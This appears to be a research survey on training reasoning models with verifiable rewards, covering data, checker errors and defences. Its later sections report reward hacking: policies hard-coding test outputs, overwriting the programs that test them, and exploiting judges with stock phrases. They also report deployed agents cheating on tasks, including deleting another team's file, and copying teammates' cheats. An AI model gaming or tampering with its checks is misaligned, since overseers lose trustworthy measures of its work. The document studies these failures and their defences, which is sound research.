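In 2022 and 2023, methods such as STaR and TRICE used known answers to improve written reasoning. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 144,000 questions from two collections of mathematics problems. A rule checked sample answers, a reward model learned from the results, and that model, rather than the rule, scored the rollouts. The policy reached 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems, which was the highest score at the time among open models of up to 70 billion parameters.

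*Tulu 3* (2024), an open recipe for training after pretraining, introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) and used the method as a last stage after supervised and preference training. Lambert, who worked on it, recalls that the method was first going to be called reinforcement learning with ground truth rewards. That name didn't fit code or precise formatting instructions, where a function can check a response but many different responses can be correct.

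DeepSeek-R1-Zero skipped the two earlier stages. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek applied GRPO directly to its pretrained base model of 671 billion parameters. The reward gave equal weight to answering correctly and to putting the reasoning between designated tags. The developers avoided learned reward models for reasoning because they had found them vulnerable to reward hacking in large training runs.

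Over 10,400 training steps, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or to 86.7% when scored on the model's most common answer across 16 attempts at each question. Responses grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and the model rechecked its work more often. Some of the improvement came in a jump at step 8,200, when the developers doubled the maximum response length to 65,536 tokens.

Later models have scored well above these results, which mattered in January 2025 because the developers had given the model no worked solutions to imitate after pretraining. The base model had still seen plenty of reasoning, since its pretraining text contained a lot of mathematics and code. *DeepSeek-R1* also reports that some web pages in that text contained answers written by OpenAI's models.

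### What people supplied

*DeepSeek-R1* argues that the key to reasoning is hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough computing power, not large-scale human annotation. Its own list of training data shows how much human work the first two involve:

| Domain | Questions | What the check needs |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26,000 | A reference number, expression or equation |
| Code | 17,000 | Hidden test cases |
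| Physics, chemistry, biology | 22,000 | The correct option out of four to eight |
| Logic | 15,000 | The correct option or number |

Another 8,000 bug-fixing problems, each with unit tests, came from real reports on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The developers left out mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to determine. The published dataset sizes may be incomplete. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps with 32 questions each, which amounted to 1.6 passes through the data. This implies about 208,000 questions, more than twice the number listed.

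To train R1-Zero, DeepSeek sampled 16 rollouts per question, about 5.3 million in all, and nobody had to score them. Teachers, contest organisers and programmers had already written most of the questions and answers for other purposes, so DeepSeek could collect them instead of commissioning them.

While preparing data for R1, the model that followed R1-Zero, the developers gathered 7,655 problems from two programming-contest sites that do not publish their tests, so they had to create their own. An earlier DeepSeek model wrote programs to generate test inputs. To check the tests, the developers relied on programs submitted by contestants. They discarded tests that known correct programs failed and kept those that exposed known wrong ones.

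Many professional tasks have no such archive. Pang, Cao and Luo (*Reasoning Pattern Matters*, 2025) studied the task of judging whether two numbers in a company's annual report refer to the same fact. They labelled 110,000 pairs from 544 reports to provide the training answers. For 10,000 of these pairs, eight annotators also wrote out the reasoning, and two financial experts checked it.

### Do people need to write solutions as well?

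Developers often train a model to imitate worked solutions, also called rationales, before reinforcement learning. For R1, human annotators rewrote some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a more conversational style, a language model used these as examples to rewrite more, and people checked the results. The developers mainly wanted to make the reasoning more readable, because R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese. After imitation alone, the model scored 71.7 for following instructions, compared with 46.6 for R1-Zero, but its accuracy on AIME mathematics problems was only 59.0%, compared with 77.9%. The developers attribute the drop to the small number of worked solutions. Reinforcement learning then raised AIME accuracy to 74.0%, and the finished R1 reached 79.8%.

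Pang and colleagues found a clearer benefit on their financial task. They first trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate the 10,000 rationales, then used RLVR on the other 100,000 pairs, which had only answers. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 83.2 on annual reports, compared with 77.1 for RLVR alone. The paper's text and results table are inconsistent about which questions the RLVR-only run used, so a difference in the amount of data may explain some of that gap.

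The model did not need many rationales, and some could be wrong. With 1,000 rationales instead of 10,000, its final F1 was 82.3, and with a quarter of those 1,000 deliberately corrupted, it was 82.6. Before reinforcement learning, the model scored 59.4 with the larger set and 49.1 with the smaller one, so RLVR closed most of the gap. Pang and colleagues conclude that the rationales mainly teach a procedure: locate each number, interpret it, match the companies and dates, then compare.

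Their method, PARO, therefore has a large reasoning model write the rationales. The model receives each question, a description of the procedure and two examples written by people, but not the answer, because it might invent a justification for it. Training on 1,000 of these rationales, followed by RLVR, gave 92.2% accuracy and an F1 of 83.6, nearly the same as the 92.3% and 83.2 achieved with 10,000 human rationales.

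Most of this tenfold saving comes from needing fewer rationales rather than from having a model write them, since 1,000 human rationales had already come within a point of 10,000. On a second task, sorting bank transactions into 62 categories, 1,000 PARO rationales led to a score of 87.9 and 1,000 human ones to 87.2. PARO did not reduce the largest part of the annotation, the 100,000 labelled answers used for RLVR. Pang and colleagues limit their claim to "patterned" tasks, in which one procedure fits every case. They exclude mathematical problem solving and competitive programming, where each problem may need its own strategy.

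### How far one labelled problem goes

Several experiments have cut the number of answers much further. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, on copies of a single problem:

| Training problems | MATH500 | Average of six mathematics tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0% | 17.6% |
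| 1 | 73.6% | 35.7% |
| 2 | 74.8% | 36.6% |
| 1,209 | 73.6% | 35.9% |

Each step sampled 1,024 rollouts for the one problem. The model was solving it almost every time before step 100, yet its average test score rose another 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000. The occasional failures probably kept the updates going, since a single wrong rollout among eight has an advantage of −2.65. Late in training, the model's reasoning on the training problem became multilingual gibberish mixed with correct steps, but its answers to test questions stayed readable and accurate.

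One problem can't teach algebra, geometry and number theory, so the model must have had most of the knowledge it needed before training. Another training problem that worked well supports this. The task is to find the wind speed that produces a given pressure on a sail, and the last step is taking the cube root of 2,048, which is about 12.7. The untrained model already gave 12.7 in 57.8% of its attempts. Training on this problem helped even though the stored answer, 12.8, was slightly wrong.

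Wang and colleagues attribute a large part of the gain to better formatting, for some single problems and for the full set. When they removed the answer check and trained the model only to vary its word choices more, its MATH500 score rose by 27.4 points. Experiments with random rewards also raise doubt about what the reward contributes.

Finding the best problem also took the answers to all 1,209 problems, because Wang and colleagues ranked them by how much the model's accuracy on each varied during an earlier 500-step run that used every answer. But the ranking may not have mattered much, since training on nearly any one of the problems they tried raised the model's MATH500 score by about 30 points or more. The exceptions were problems so hard that the model rarely earned a reward.

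For a model with strong mathematical pretraining, training on a handful of answers can produce much of the improvement that a thousand would. We shouldn't expect the same on a task the model has rarely seen. Pang and colleagues chose their financial tasks partly because such material is rare in pretraining data. They used tens of thousands of answers for each task but did not test whether fewer would be enough.

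### New ability or better odds?

If one problem can double a score, RLVR may be making existing solutions more likely instead of teaching new ones. Researchers call this sharpening. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested the idea by giving models many attempts at each question. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. For a question that the model solves with probability $p$,

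$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

A model that solves a question 1% of the time has a pass@256 of about 92%. Suppose a base model solves question A 30% of the time and question B 2% of the time, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0%. The average pass@1 rises from 16% to 45%, but the average pass@256 falls from over 99% to 50% because the trained model can no longer solve question B.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern when they compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, code and visual problems, using the same prompts and sampling settings. The mathematics models had between 7 and 32 billion parameters. The trained models did better at small $k$, but their starting models overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at $k=128$. On AIME 2024, the trained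 model solved almost no questions that the base model could not.

The researchers then checked whether the base model was just guessing. They read every solution that reached the correct answer on the hardest solvable questions in GSM8K, a collection of school arithmetic problems. The base model had at least one soundly reasoned solution for 24 of its 25 questions, and the trained model had one for 23 of its 25. The code results looked the same, and a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

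In another test, which covered only two questions, the trained model's solutions were among the responses that the base model was most likely to write. Six optimisers gave similar results, so the choice of algorithm does not seem to explain the pattern. Distillation, in which a model imitates solutions from a stronger one, did raise the whole pass@k curve. *DeepSeekMath* had already reported in 2024 that reinforcement learning made the correct answer win majority votes more often but did not raise pass@k.

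Pass@k still needs careful interpretation, because whether a model "can" solve a question depends on how many attempts the researcher allows. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random text would eventually contain a correct solution. A solution that appears once in 500 attempts is also of little use without a way to recognise it. Making that solution likely on the first try is a large practical gain, even if the base model could in principle have produced it.

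### Budgets, noise and leaked questions

Some reported gains are smaller than they look. In *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) retested published models under one standard setup, averaging 32 single attempts. On AIME 2024, Open-RS3-1.5B fell from a reported 46.7% to 30.9%, and STILL-3-1.5B from 39.3% to 31.5%. Other results held up, and DAPO's model rose from 50.0% to 51.6%. AIME has so few questions that changing the random seed or sampling settings can move a score by three to five points.

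A separate problem is contamination, because a model may have seen the test questions during pretraining. Tu and colleagues showed models the first 80% of each question and checked whether they could complete it and give the right answer. Qwen2.5-Math-7B did both for 58.0% of the questions in MATH-500, an older public test, but for none in AIME 2025, which was too recent to be in its training data. A Llama model did both for 2.8% of MATH-500 and none of AIME 2025. On a factual test outside mathematics, the Qwen models had no consistent advantage over the Llama model.

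The probe can't completely separate memory from skill, because AIME is much harder than MATH-500 and a strong model could sometimes guess the end of an easy question it hadn't seen. Still, a gap this large makes memorisation very likely, and that affects many RLVR experiments. Wang and colleagues' main result comes from a Qwen mathematics model tested on MATH-500, so part of the improvement from training on one problem may have come from remembered solutions.

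Contamination can bias results in either direction. Tu and colleagues warn that it makes sharpening look like new ability, because better recall raises the score. It could also favour Yue and colleagues' conclusion, because a base model that has memorised a solution may produce it once in 256 attempts and so appear to solve more questions by reasoning than it can.

### The replies, and the position in 2026

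The first reply was that the training runs had been too short. As Tu and colleagues describe it, *ProRL* (2025) trains for much longer on varied tasks, keeps a KL penalty and periodically resets the reference model. It reports solutions that sampling from the base model did not reach, with the largest gains where the base model was weakest. When Tu and colleagues retested the ProRL model, its AIME scores were within about three points of the published scores, but its Minerva score was nearly nine points lower. The resets may be important, since Yue and colleagues found that an ordinary KL penalty lowered pass@128 without improving pass@1.

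Another reply is that pass@k should count an attempt only if its reasoning is valid and its answer is correct. RLVR often shows larger gains by this measure. Yue and colleagues checked reasoning by hand and found little difference between the base and trained models, but they covered only a few dozen questions.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept that pass@256 falls but dispute what the fall means. The benefit to pass@k of a small increase in $p$ is

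$$\frac{\partial}{\partial p}\big[1-(1-p)^k\big] = k(1-p)^{k-1}.$$

If the model solves a question once in eight attempts, its pass@256 on that question is already almost exactly 1. Further training on the question can barely raise pass@256, but it still concentrates the policy on the solutions it already produces most often. Pass@256 can improve meaningfully only on questions with no correct rollout, and most updates in standard training come from other questions.

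Their experiments with Qwen2.5-Math-7B fit this account. Between the 5th and 20th passes through the training data, average pass@1 on two hard benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Early in training, the model solved some questions that the base model had failed 256 times, but it failed a larger number that the base model had solved. Chance accounts for some of these changes, because a model that solves a question 0.3% of the time has a 46% chance of failing all 256 attempts.

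Their other experiment is harder to explain by chance. When they updated the model only on questions with no correct rollout, pass@256 rose above the base model's level on difficult benchmarks. When all eight rollouts are wrong, there is no correct answer to reinforce, so the updates must work by making the wrong answers less likely. GRPO, the usual optimiser, can't do this because it gives every rollout in such a group zero advantage. A drop in overall pass@256 therefore doesn't prove that a model learned nothing new, and GRPO may be discarding the questions that matter most for new ability.

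Two studies from November 2026 favour sharpening, but neither is conclusive. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, found that first-try accuracy rose from 58.0% to 61.3% and pass@256 from 94.5% to 96.9%. They take the initial 94.5% as evidence that the model already had the knowledge. However, pass@256 rose in this study, whereas Yue and colleagues had seen it fall.

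Their better evidence comes from probes, simple classifiers they trained to detect planted reasoning errors from the model's internal activity. The probes' accuracy barely changed across 13 saved versions of the model. Other probes could distinguish early versions from late ones at the final answer, but hardly at all during the reasoning steps. This suggests that training changed how the model commits to an answer more than how it reasons, at least as far as simple probes can detect.

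*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of reinforcement learning runs, reports that a base model solved 20 of 30 problems within 64 attempts and the trained model solved 19. The trained model solved none of the ten problems that the base model had failed, and the developers cancelled a planned longer run. They note that 30 problems is a small sample and that they did not test ProRL's recipe.

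On balance, ordinary RLVR runs seem mostly to make a model more likely to produce solutions it could already reach. Training longer, or concentrating on questions the model currently fails, may add new ability, but the evidence for this is thinner. Nearly all of these experiments used open models with at most 32 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence about the much larger runs behind today's leading models.

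The dispute also affects which answers are worth paying people to prepare. With GRPO and eight rollouts per question, a question the model solves half the time gives a learning signal in more than 99% of groups. At a 1% success rate, only about 8% of groups give one, so most of the sampling on that question is wasted, however carefully someone prepared its answer.

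## What must a training environment provide, and what happens when its checks are wrong?

A reference answer can be used to compute a reward only if a checker compares the rollout with it. An environment that does more than compare answers can train more kinds of reasoning, but it takes more work to build and has more parts that can give a wrong result.

### Four kinds of environment

| Environment | What someone must build | Cost of running it | Adding a task | Reasoning it can train |
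|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer checker | Rules that find the answer and recognise equivalent forms | Negligible for rules, a model call for harder comparisons | Write a question and its answer | Problems with one short answer |
| Code sandbox | An isolated machine with the right software, plus tests | Running every rollout on every test | Write a description and tests | Programming and bug fixing |
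| Proof checker | Formal definitions of the subject matter | Checking every proof by computer | Write a formal statement | Mathematical proof |
| Multi-step world | Tools, data, a way to reset them, and a grader | Many model calls and actions per rollout | Set a starting state, a goal and a grader | Planning, tool use, recovering from mistakes |

An answer checker has to recognise that 0.5 and 1/2 are the same number, which a plain text comparison can't do. The checker tests only the final answer, so it can't directly train a model to write valid proofs.

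A code sandbox has to be isolated because a rollout might delete files or run forever. The setup can be small. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained models on 374 short Python problems with three tests each, and each training run used about 64 H100 GPU-hours. Fixing a bug in a real project requires a much larger setup because the sandbox must contain the whole project and the software it depends on.

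In a multi-step environment, the policy acts, receives a result and acts again. Later results depend on earlier decisions, and the policy usually observes only part of the environment's state, as Yang and colleagues point out. Each rollout needs a fresh copy of the starting state. If the policy deletes an email in one rollout, the next must start with that email back in the inbox. At the end, a grader typically checks the environment's final state, such as whether the right message went to the right person.

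### Proof checkers as a reward source

Lean is a programming language for mathematics in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The developer supplies a formal statement, but no answer or reference proof. The policy writes a proof, and the reward is 1 if Lean's core program, the kernel, accepts it. Because the reward depends on every step, a rollout can't earn it through two mistakes that cancel out, as it can with a checker that tests only the final answer.

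The weak point is the formal statement. Suppose a developer wants a proof that there are infinitely many primes and writes "for every natural number $n$ there is a prime $p$ with $p - n \ge 0$". In ordinary arithmetic this expresses the intended claim, that some prime is at least as large as $n$. But Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so Lean evaluates 2 − 50 as 0. The prime 2 then satisfies the condition for every $n$, and a one-line proof earns the full reward.

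Such errors are common enough to matter. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards. One, an audit of five formal benchmarks, reported 4,833 defects, 398 of them confirmed by mechanical proof. Some statements were trivially true, which inflates scores, and others were impossible to prove, which lowers them.

Another system in the review translates ordinary mathematical answers into formal statements and then tries to prove them. Of the answers it accepted, 84.5% were correct. Training that used it to check the policy's most common answer gave nearly the same results as training with the true answers. One model averaged 35.40 across nine benchmarks with this check, compared with 35.56 with the true answers. A proof checker can therefore reduce the need for stored answers, even when the translation is imperfect.

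### Generating environments automatically

*EnvHarness* (2026) and several related projects are motivated by the work required to build environments by hand. *EnvHarness* adds components around an existing environment to change its tasks, but leaves the environment and its human-built verifier unchanged. The new tasks therefore don't need a new verifier, though any error in the old one carries over.

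*ClawEnvKit* (2026) generates more of the environment from scratch. A user might request ten email-management tasks of medium difficulty. A language model writes the tasks, lists the tools the agent may use, prepares the data and sets the scoring rules. It can also create a mock service if none exists. A validator rejects badly formed or impossible tasks, such as one that asks for tomorrow's emails. The system retries up to three times before discarding a task.

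In *From Trainee to Trainer* (2026), a language model redesigns the environment between stages of training. Given a summary of the policy's behaviour and failures, it proposes the next configuration. The researchers tested this method on a path-finding game. A developer can also replace the real software with a model that predicts how it would respond. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) includes WebWorld, a simulator of this kind for training web agents.

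A generated task is useful only if its checker works, and language models often write poor checkers. In one study in Gupta and Joshi's review, models wrote new tests to repair weak ones in software tasks. The new tests were defective 61.9% of the time and rejected the known correct solution. Running each repair in a container before accepting it worked better, fixing 9 of 11 exploitable tasks for a total of $3.60. Running a repair can catch a test that rejects a correct program, but it can't show that the task resembles the real work, which Yang and colleagues list as a separate requirement, along with variety and solvability.

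### How a small error rate can dominate the reward

A checker can reject a correct rollout, which is a false negative, or accept a wrong one, which is a false positive. Suppose 1% of rollouts on a hard question are correct, and the checker rejects 10% of the correct ones and accepts 5% of the wrong ones. Of 10,000 rollouts, 100 are correct, and 90 of these earn a reward. The other 9,900 are wrong, and 495 of them earn a reward. So 495 of the 585 rewarded rollouts, about 85%, are wrong.

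On a question that the model solves half the time, the same checker would reward 4,500 correct rollouts and 250 wrong ones, so only about 5% of the rewards would be mistaken. False positives therefore do the most damage on hard questions. At a 1% success rate, with GRPO and groups of eight, the faulty checker gives a learning signal in 38% of groups, compared with 8% for an accurate checker. But in about four out of five of the groups with a signal, every rewarded rollout is wrong.

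This sounds fatal, but training can still work if the errors are random. Let $\rho^+$ be the false-positive rate and $\rho^-$ the false-negative rate, and let $r^*$ be 1 for a correct rollout and 0 for a wrong one. The expected reward is then

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r\mid r^*] = \rho^+ + J\,r^*, \qquad J = 1-\rho^+-\rho^-.$$

GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, which removes the constant $\rho^+$ and leaves a signal proportional to $J$. In this example, the checker rewards 90% of correct rollouts and 5% of wrong ones, so $J$ is 0.85. If the wrong answers all differ from one another, no single mistake is rewarded often enough to become more common.

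If the accepted 5% all share one feature, such as a phrase that confuses the checker, GRPO reinforces that phrase more strongly than the correct answer. The phrase earns a reward every time, while a correct answer earns one only 90% of the time, and the phrase starts out about five times as common.

### How often real checkers are wrong

When mathematical answer checkers make mistakes, they mostly reject correct answers. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found that rule-based checkers were almost always right when they accepted an answer but rejected many correct ones. According to Gupta and Joshi, the checkers in that study recognised 86–93% of correct answers in mathematics, but only 35–58% in general science, where answers vary more in wording. *TinyV* (2025) traces many of these errors to ordinary language in the answer. Of the 226,000 rejected responses it audited, 38.5% were correct.

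A checker's configuration can greatly affect which answers it accepts. In one audit, four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of answers equivalent to the correct one. The audit also found a checker that accepted answers off by one whenever the correct answer was 10,000 or more. Two papers that both use "exact answer checking" can therefore train models on quite different rewards.

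Tests for code mostly make the opposite error, accepting wrong programs, because a few tests can't cover every input. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, an automated attacker found a known-incorrect fix that passed the tests for 28.5% of the sampled tasks. Wrong acceptances are also often hard to confirm. The standard tests for MBPP, the set of Python problems that Plesner and colleagues used, accepted 15.3% of a model's programs that a stricter set rejected, but inspection found that only about half of these were wrong.

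Language models used as verifiers tend to accept too many wrong answers. On MATH-500, one model accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones, while a rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of correct ones. But a reward model for mathematics accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

These rates also change during training, because the policy's answers change. Gupta and Joshi describe a verifier that had no stored answers and rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a stronger one. It rejected 49% of correct answers to the hardest questions, compared with 0.6% for the easiest. This test didn't involve reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show how closely a verifier used in training would match this pattern.

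### Training on deliberately wrong rewards

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives how random errors in the check should affect training. If $J$ is positive, training still moves in the right direction but more slowly. If $J$ is zero, the policy learns nothing from the check, and if $J$ is negative, the policy gets worse. In code experiments, false positives did more damage than false negatives at the same $J$. With $J = 0.3$, the final score was 14.6 when most errors were false positives and 16.0 when most were false negatives, compared with 20.8 for clean rewards.

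Plesner and colleagues tested the effects of both the number of errors and their distribution. They trained Qwen3 8B on the Python problems, deliberately reversed some test results, and measured the finished models with accurate tests. When they reversed every result in randomly chosen groups of eight rollouts, the average score stayed within 1 point of clean training at noise rates up to 20%. The loss was 2.0 points at 30% and substantial from 40%. These estimates are uncertain, and at 20% noise the confidence interval included a loss of 2.9 points.

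Errors in individual rollouts did more harm than errors affecting whole groups. With 10% noise, the best score fell from 0.900 in clean training to 0.864 with individual errors and 0.891 with group errors.

In the primes question, reversing every reward in the group gives the three correct rollouts an advantage of −1.29 and the five wrong ones +0.77, the opposite of the correct update. If this happens 20% of the time, the average update still points in the right direction, at 60% of its usual strength. If all eight rollouts are wrong, reversing every reward still leaves the rewards equal, so the advantages stay at zero. Reversing only one reward gives that wrong rollout an advantage of +2.65. On hard questions, where most groups are entirely wrong, errors on individual rollouts therefore create many strong updates towards wrong answers.

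The researchers also replaced the tests with a language model that predicted whether each program would pass. Training with a 30-billion-parameter judge led to a best score of 0.871, compared with only 0.704 for a 4-billion-parameter judge. Each result comes from one run, and the judges differ in both how often they make mistakes and what kind they make. But the smaller judge lowered the score much more than any of the 10% noise conditions did, so experiments with random noise are a poor guide to how well a weak judge will do.

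How much reward noise training can tolerate also depends on the model being trained. In experiments by Lv and colleagues that Gupta and Joshi review, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 when the rewards for 40% of questions were reversed, compared with 75.9% without noise. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the rewards for 30% of questions were reversed.

Wrong answer keys are harder to tolerate than random reversals because they repeat the same error on every pass through the data. If the key for the primes question says 9, the four rollouts that count 1 as a prime earn a reward each time. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) tested this by using the model's own wrong answers as labels. Of the labels that looked wrong, 16.4% turned out to be correct and had to be removed first. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points with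 10% wrong labels and by 9.8 points when every label was wrong.

That last result is surprisingly mild, which should make us cautious about all of these experiments. Even random rewards, with $J = 0$, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 21.4 points in one experiment, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse, and most of the Qwen gain disappeared on the newer AIME 2025. Researchers still disagree about whether the Qwen gain comes from memorised questions, a side effect of clipping, or the strength of the starting model. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model, so the apparent tolerance of noisy rewards may partly reflect what Qwen models learned before reinforcement learning.

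### Does an automatic check eliminate reward hacking?

Srivastava and Aggarwal acknowledge that a policy will exploit gaps in an incomplete set of tests. This is more accurate than their earlier claim that RLVR "effectively eliminates the risk of reward hacking" because a model cannot trick a compiler or a formal proof checker. A program can compile and run exactly as written without doing the intended task.

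The earlier tests for a function that counts primes expected 8 for 20, 15 for 50 and 0 for 2. A function that returns those three numbers for those three inputs passes every test without counting any primes. Gupta and Joshi report that Helff and colleagues found this kind of shortcut in training. The tasks asked for a general rule that explains a set of labelled examples, but the checker tested only the labels. Models trained with RLVR learned to list the labels one by one, and one model did this on up to 74% of hard tasks. The checker's reward began to diverge from real performance after about 250 training steps.

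A policy with access to the checker can also change it. In experiments by Khalifa and colleagues, the policy could overwrite the program that ran its tests. Two of eight models learned to do this through reinforcement learning alone, and their real performance stopped improving. Six models first imitated another model's solutions, 1.2% of which contained this kind of cheating. Two of these six began to cheat within 100 steps, and their real performance collapsed. Wu and colleagues gave Phi-4-mini a similar opportunity, and it eventually cheated in 99.9% of rollouts and solved only 1.2% of its coding problems. Its early attempts to cheat failed and became rarer before it found one that worked, so a fall in cheating during training doesn't necessarily mean the problem has gone away.

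But a faulty checker does not always lead to reward hacking. Egashira and colleagues deliberately added false positives to an arithmetic checker. When the checker rewarded any answer containing the word "python", accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. But when it rewarded the chosen feature only half the time, the policy did not exploit the flaw, because correct answers earned more reward. In another experiment, incomplete MBPP tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on separate tests by only 0.20 points, and wrong acceptances did not increase over 800 steps.

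Language-model verifiers are easier to exploit than strict rules, and policies can overoptimise against them much as they do against learned reward models. When one judge rewarded phrases that introduce reasoning, 94% of the policy's outputs became just "Thought Process:". With another judge, five of ten training runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers. RLVR therefore doesn't eliminate reward hacking, though it is reasonable to say that a strict rule usually makes fewer exploitable mistakes than a judge does. How much safer the rule is depends on what it leaves unchecked and whether the policy can alter it.

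### Defences and their results

The simplest remedy for false negatives is to add a second check. *TinyV* consults a 1.5-billion-parameter model only when the rule rejects an answer, which raised scores by 2.6–2.8 points and made each training step 6% slower. *From Accuracy to Robustness* also combined a rule with a model and gained 2.3 points, but training took 25.7% longer. Its fine-tuned generative verifier also became easier to exploit, and the reward began to diverge from true correctness at about step 450. A verifier that is more accurate on a fixed set of answers can therefore provide a worse reward during training.

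If the error rates are known, the optimiser can correct for them. One correction estimates the false-negative rate by sending about 10% of rejected answers to a small model. It raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2 when the errors depended on answer format, but gained only 1.2–2.8 points with real verifiers. It also failed on wrong labels based on the model's own mistakes, even when given the true error rates.

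Closing a specific loophole tends to work better. In Helff and colleagues' rule-finding tasks, the reward stayed close to real performance when the verifier also required the rule to hold on logically equivalent versions of the task. Tightening the graders for tool-using agents cut exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% without reducing task success, although this was tested on agents that had already been trained. Repairing the 18 worst MBPP test sets removed about half of the cases where wrong code passed.

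Other defences reduce cheating without removing its cause. Training a judge on phrases known to fool it cut the average number of false positives in a run from 655 to 42 and eliminated the collapses they had caused. A new search still found phrases that fooled the improved judge 8.75–31% of the time. Egashira and colleagues replaced the faulty checker with a perfect one at regular intervals. They had to use the perfect checker every second step to prevent collapse, and even then the policy kept producing the rewarded word.

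Wu and colleagues used the policy's internal activity to identify rollouts that took a shortcut, then reduced those rollouts' advantage. Cheating fell from 99.9% to 24.9% and the share of problems solved rose from 1.2% to 12.0%, but the model still cheated more often than it solved problems. Only seven of the studies in Gupta and Joshi's review tested defences against exploitable false positives during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models.

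Reward hacking is also hard to detect, because the usual judges can miss the same tricks as the original checker. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) places known loopholes inside command-line tasks so that a program can record when an agent uses one. This reliably counts uses of the planted loopholes, but agents may also find others.

### Cheating by finished agents

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It averages the share of runs with cheating over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives further results from the same test:

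| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Four models with downloadable weights scored between 16.6% and 44.1%. Small differences mean little, since the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan also defines cheating broadly. In one case, an agent asked to free up space in a shared cache deleted a file that another team was using. That goes against the intent of the task, but it differs from learning to fool a test during training.

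These rates were measured on finished agents, so they do not isolate the effect of RLVR. The models differ in their pretraining, reinforcement learning and safety training, and a developer may have used many verifiable rewards and then trained the model not to exploit them. Measuring that effect would require comparing versions of the same model trained with and without RLVR.

An agent's situation also changes how often it cheats. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Of the agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. After an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated.

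## How far can reference answers and rubrics extend rewards beyond mathematics and code?

A rule can check an answer only if the answer has a form that a program recognises, and many answers don't, even in mathematics. Su, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, found that rules could check only 60.3% of the mathematics problems they took from real exams and 45.4% of college questions from many subjects. The other questions still have right and wrong answers, but their answers are phrases, lists or short explanations.

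### Three kinds of task

Partly checkable tasks lie between exactly checkable ones, such as counting primes, and fully open-ended ones, such as writing a poem. No program can decide whether an answer to a partly checkable task is right, but someone can write down a correct answer or a list of what a good answer must contain. A diagnosis has a correct answer that doctors can phrase in many ways, and advice to a patient has requirements, such as naming the warning signs. For open-ended tasks, people can't settle the requirements beforehand, so developers mostly rely on human preferences or an RLAIF judge.

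A question's format affects how easily a program can check the answer. Su and colleagues used ExamQA, a collection of 638,000 college-level multiple-choice questions that experts wrote for exams in at least 48 subjects. A program can easily check which option a model picked, but Su and colleagues removed the options so that the model had to answer in its own words. This made the questions only partly checkable.

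### Verifiers that compare an answer with a reference

Su and colleagues gave this comparison to a language model. The verifier receives the question $q$, the reference answer $a$ and the last line of the rollout, $o_T$, and outputs a verdict $c$, which is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The binary reward is the verdict itself. The soft reward uses the verifier's probabilities:

$$r_{\text{soft}} = \begin{cases}\pi_\phi(1\mid q,a,o_T) & \text{if } c=1\\ 1-\pi_\phi(0\mid q,a,o_T) & \text{if } c=0\end{cases}$$

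If the verifier gives probability 0.7 to a match and 0.3 to a mismatch, the soft reward is always 0.7. The binary reward depends on the sampled verdict, so it is 1 in 70% of draws and 0 in the rest. It has the same average as the soft reward but more noise.

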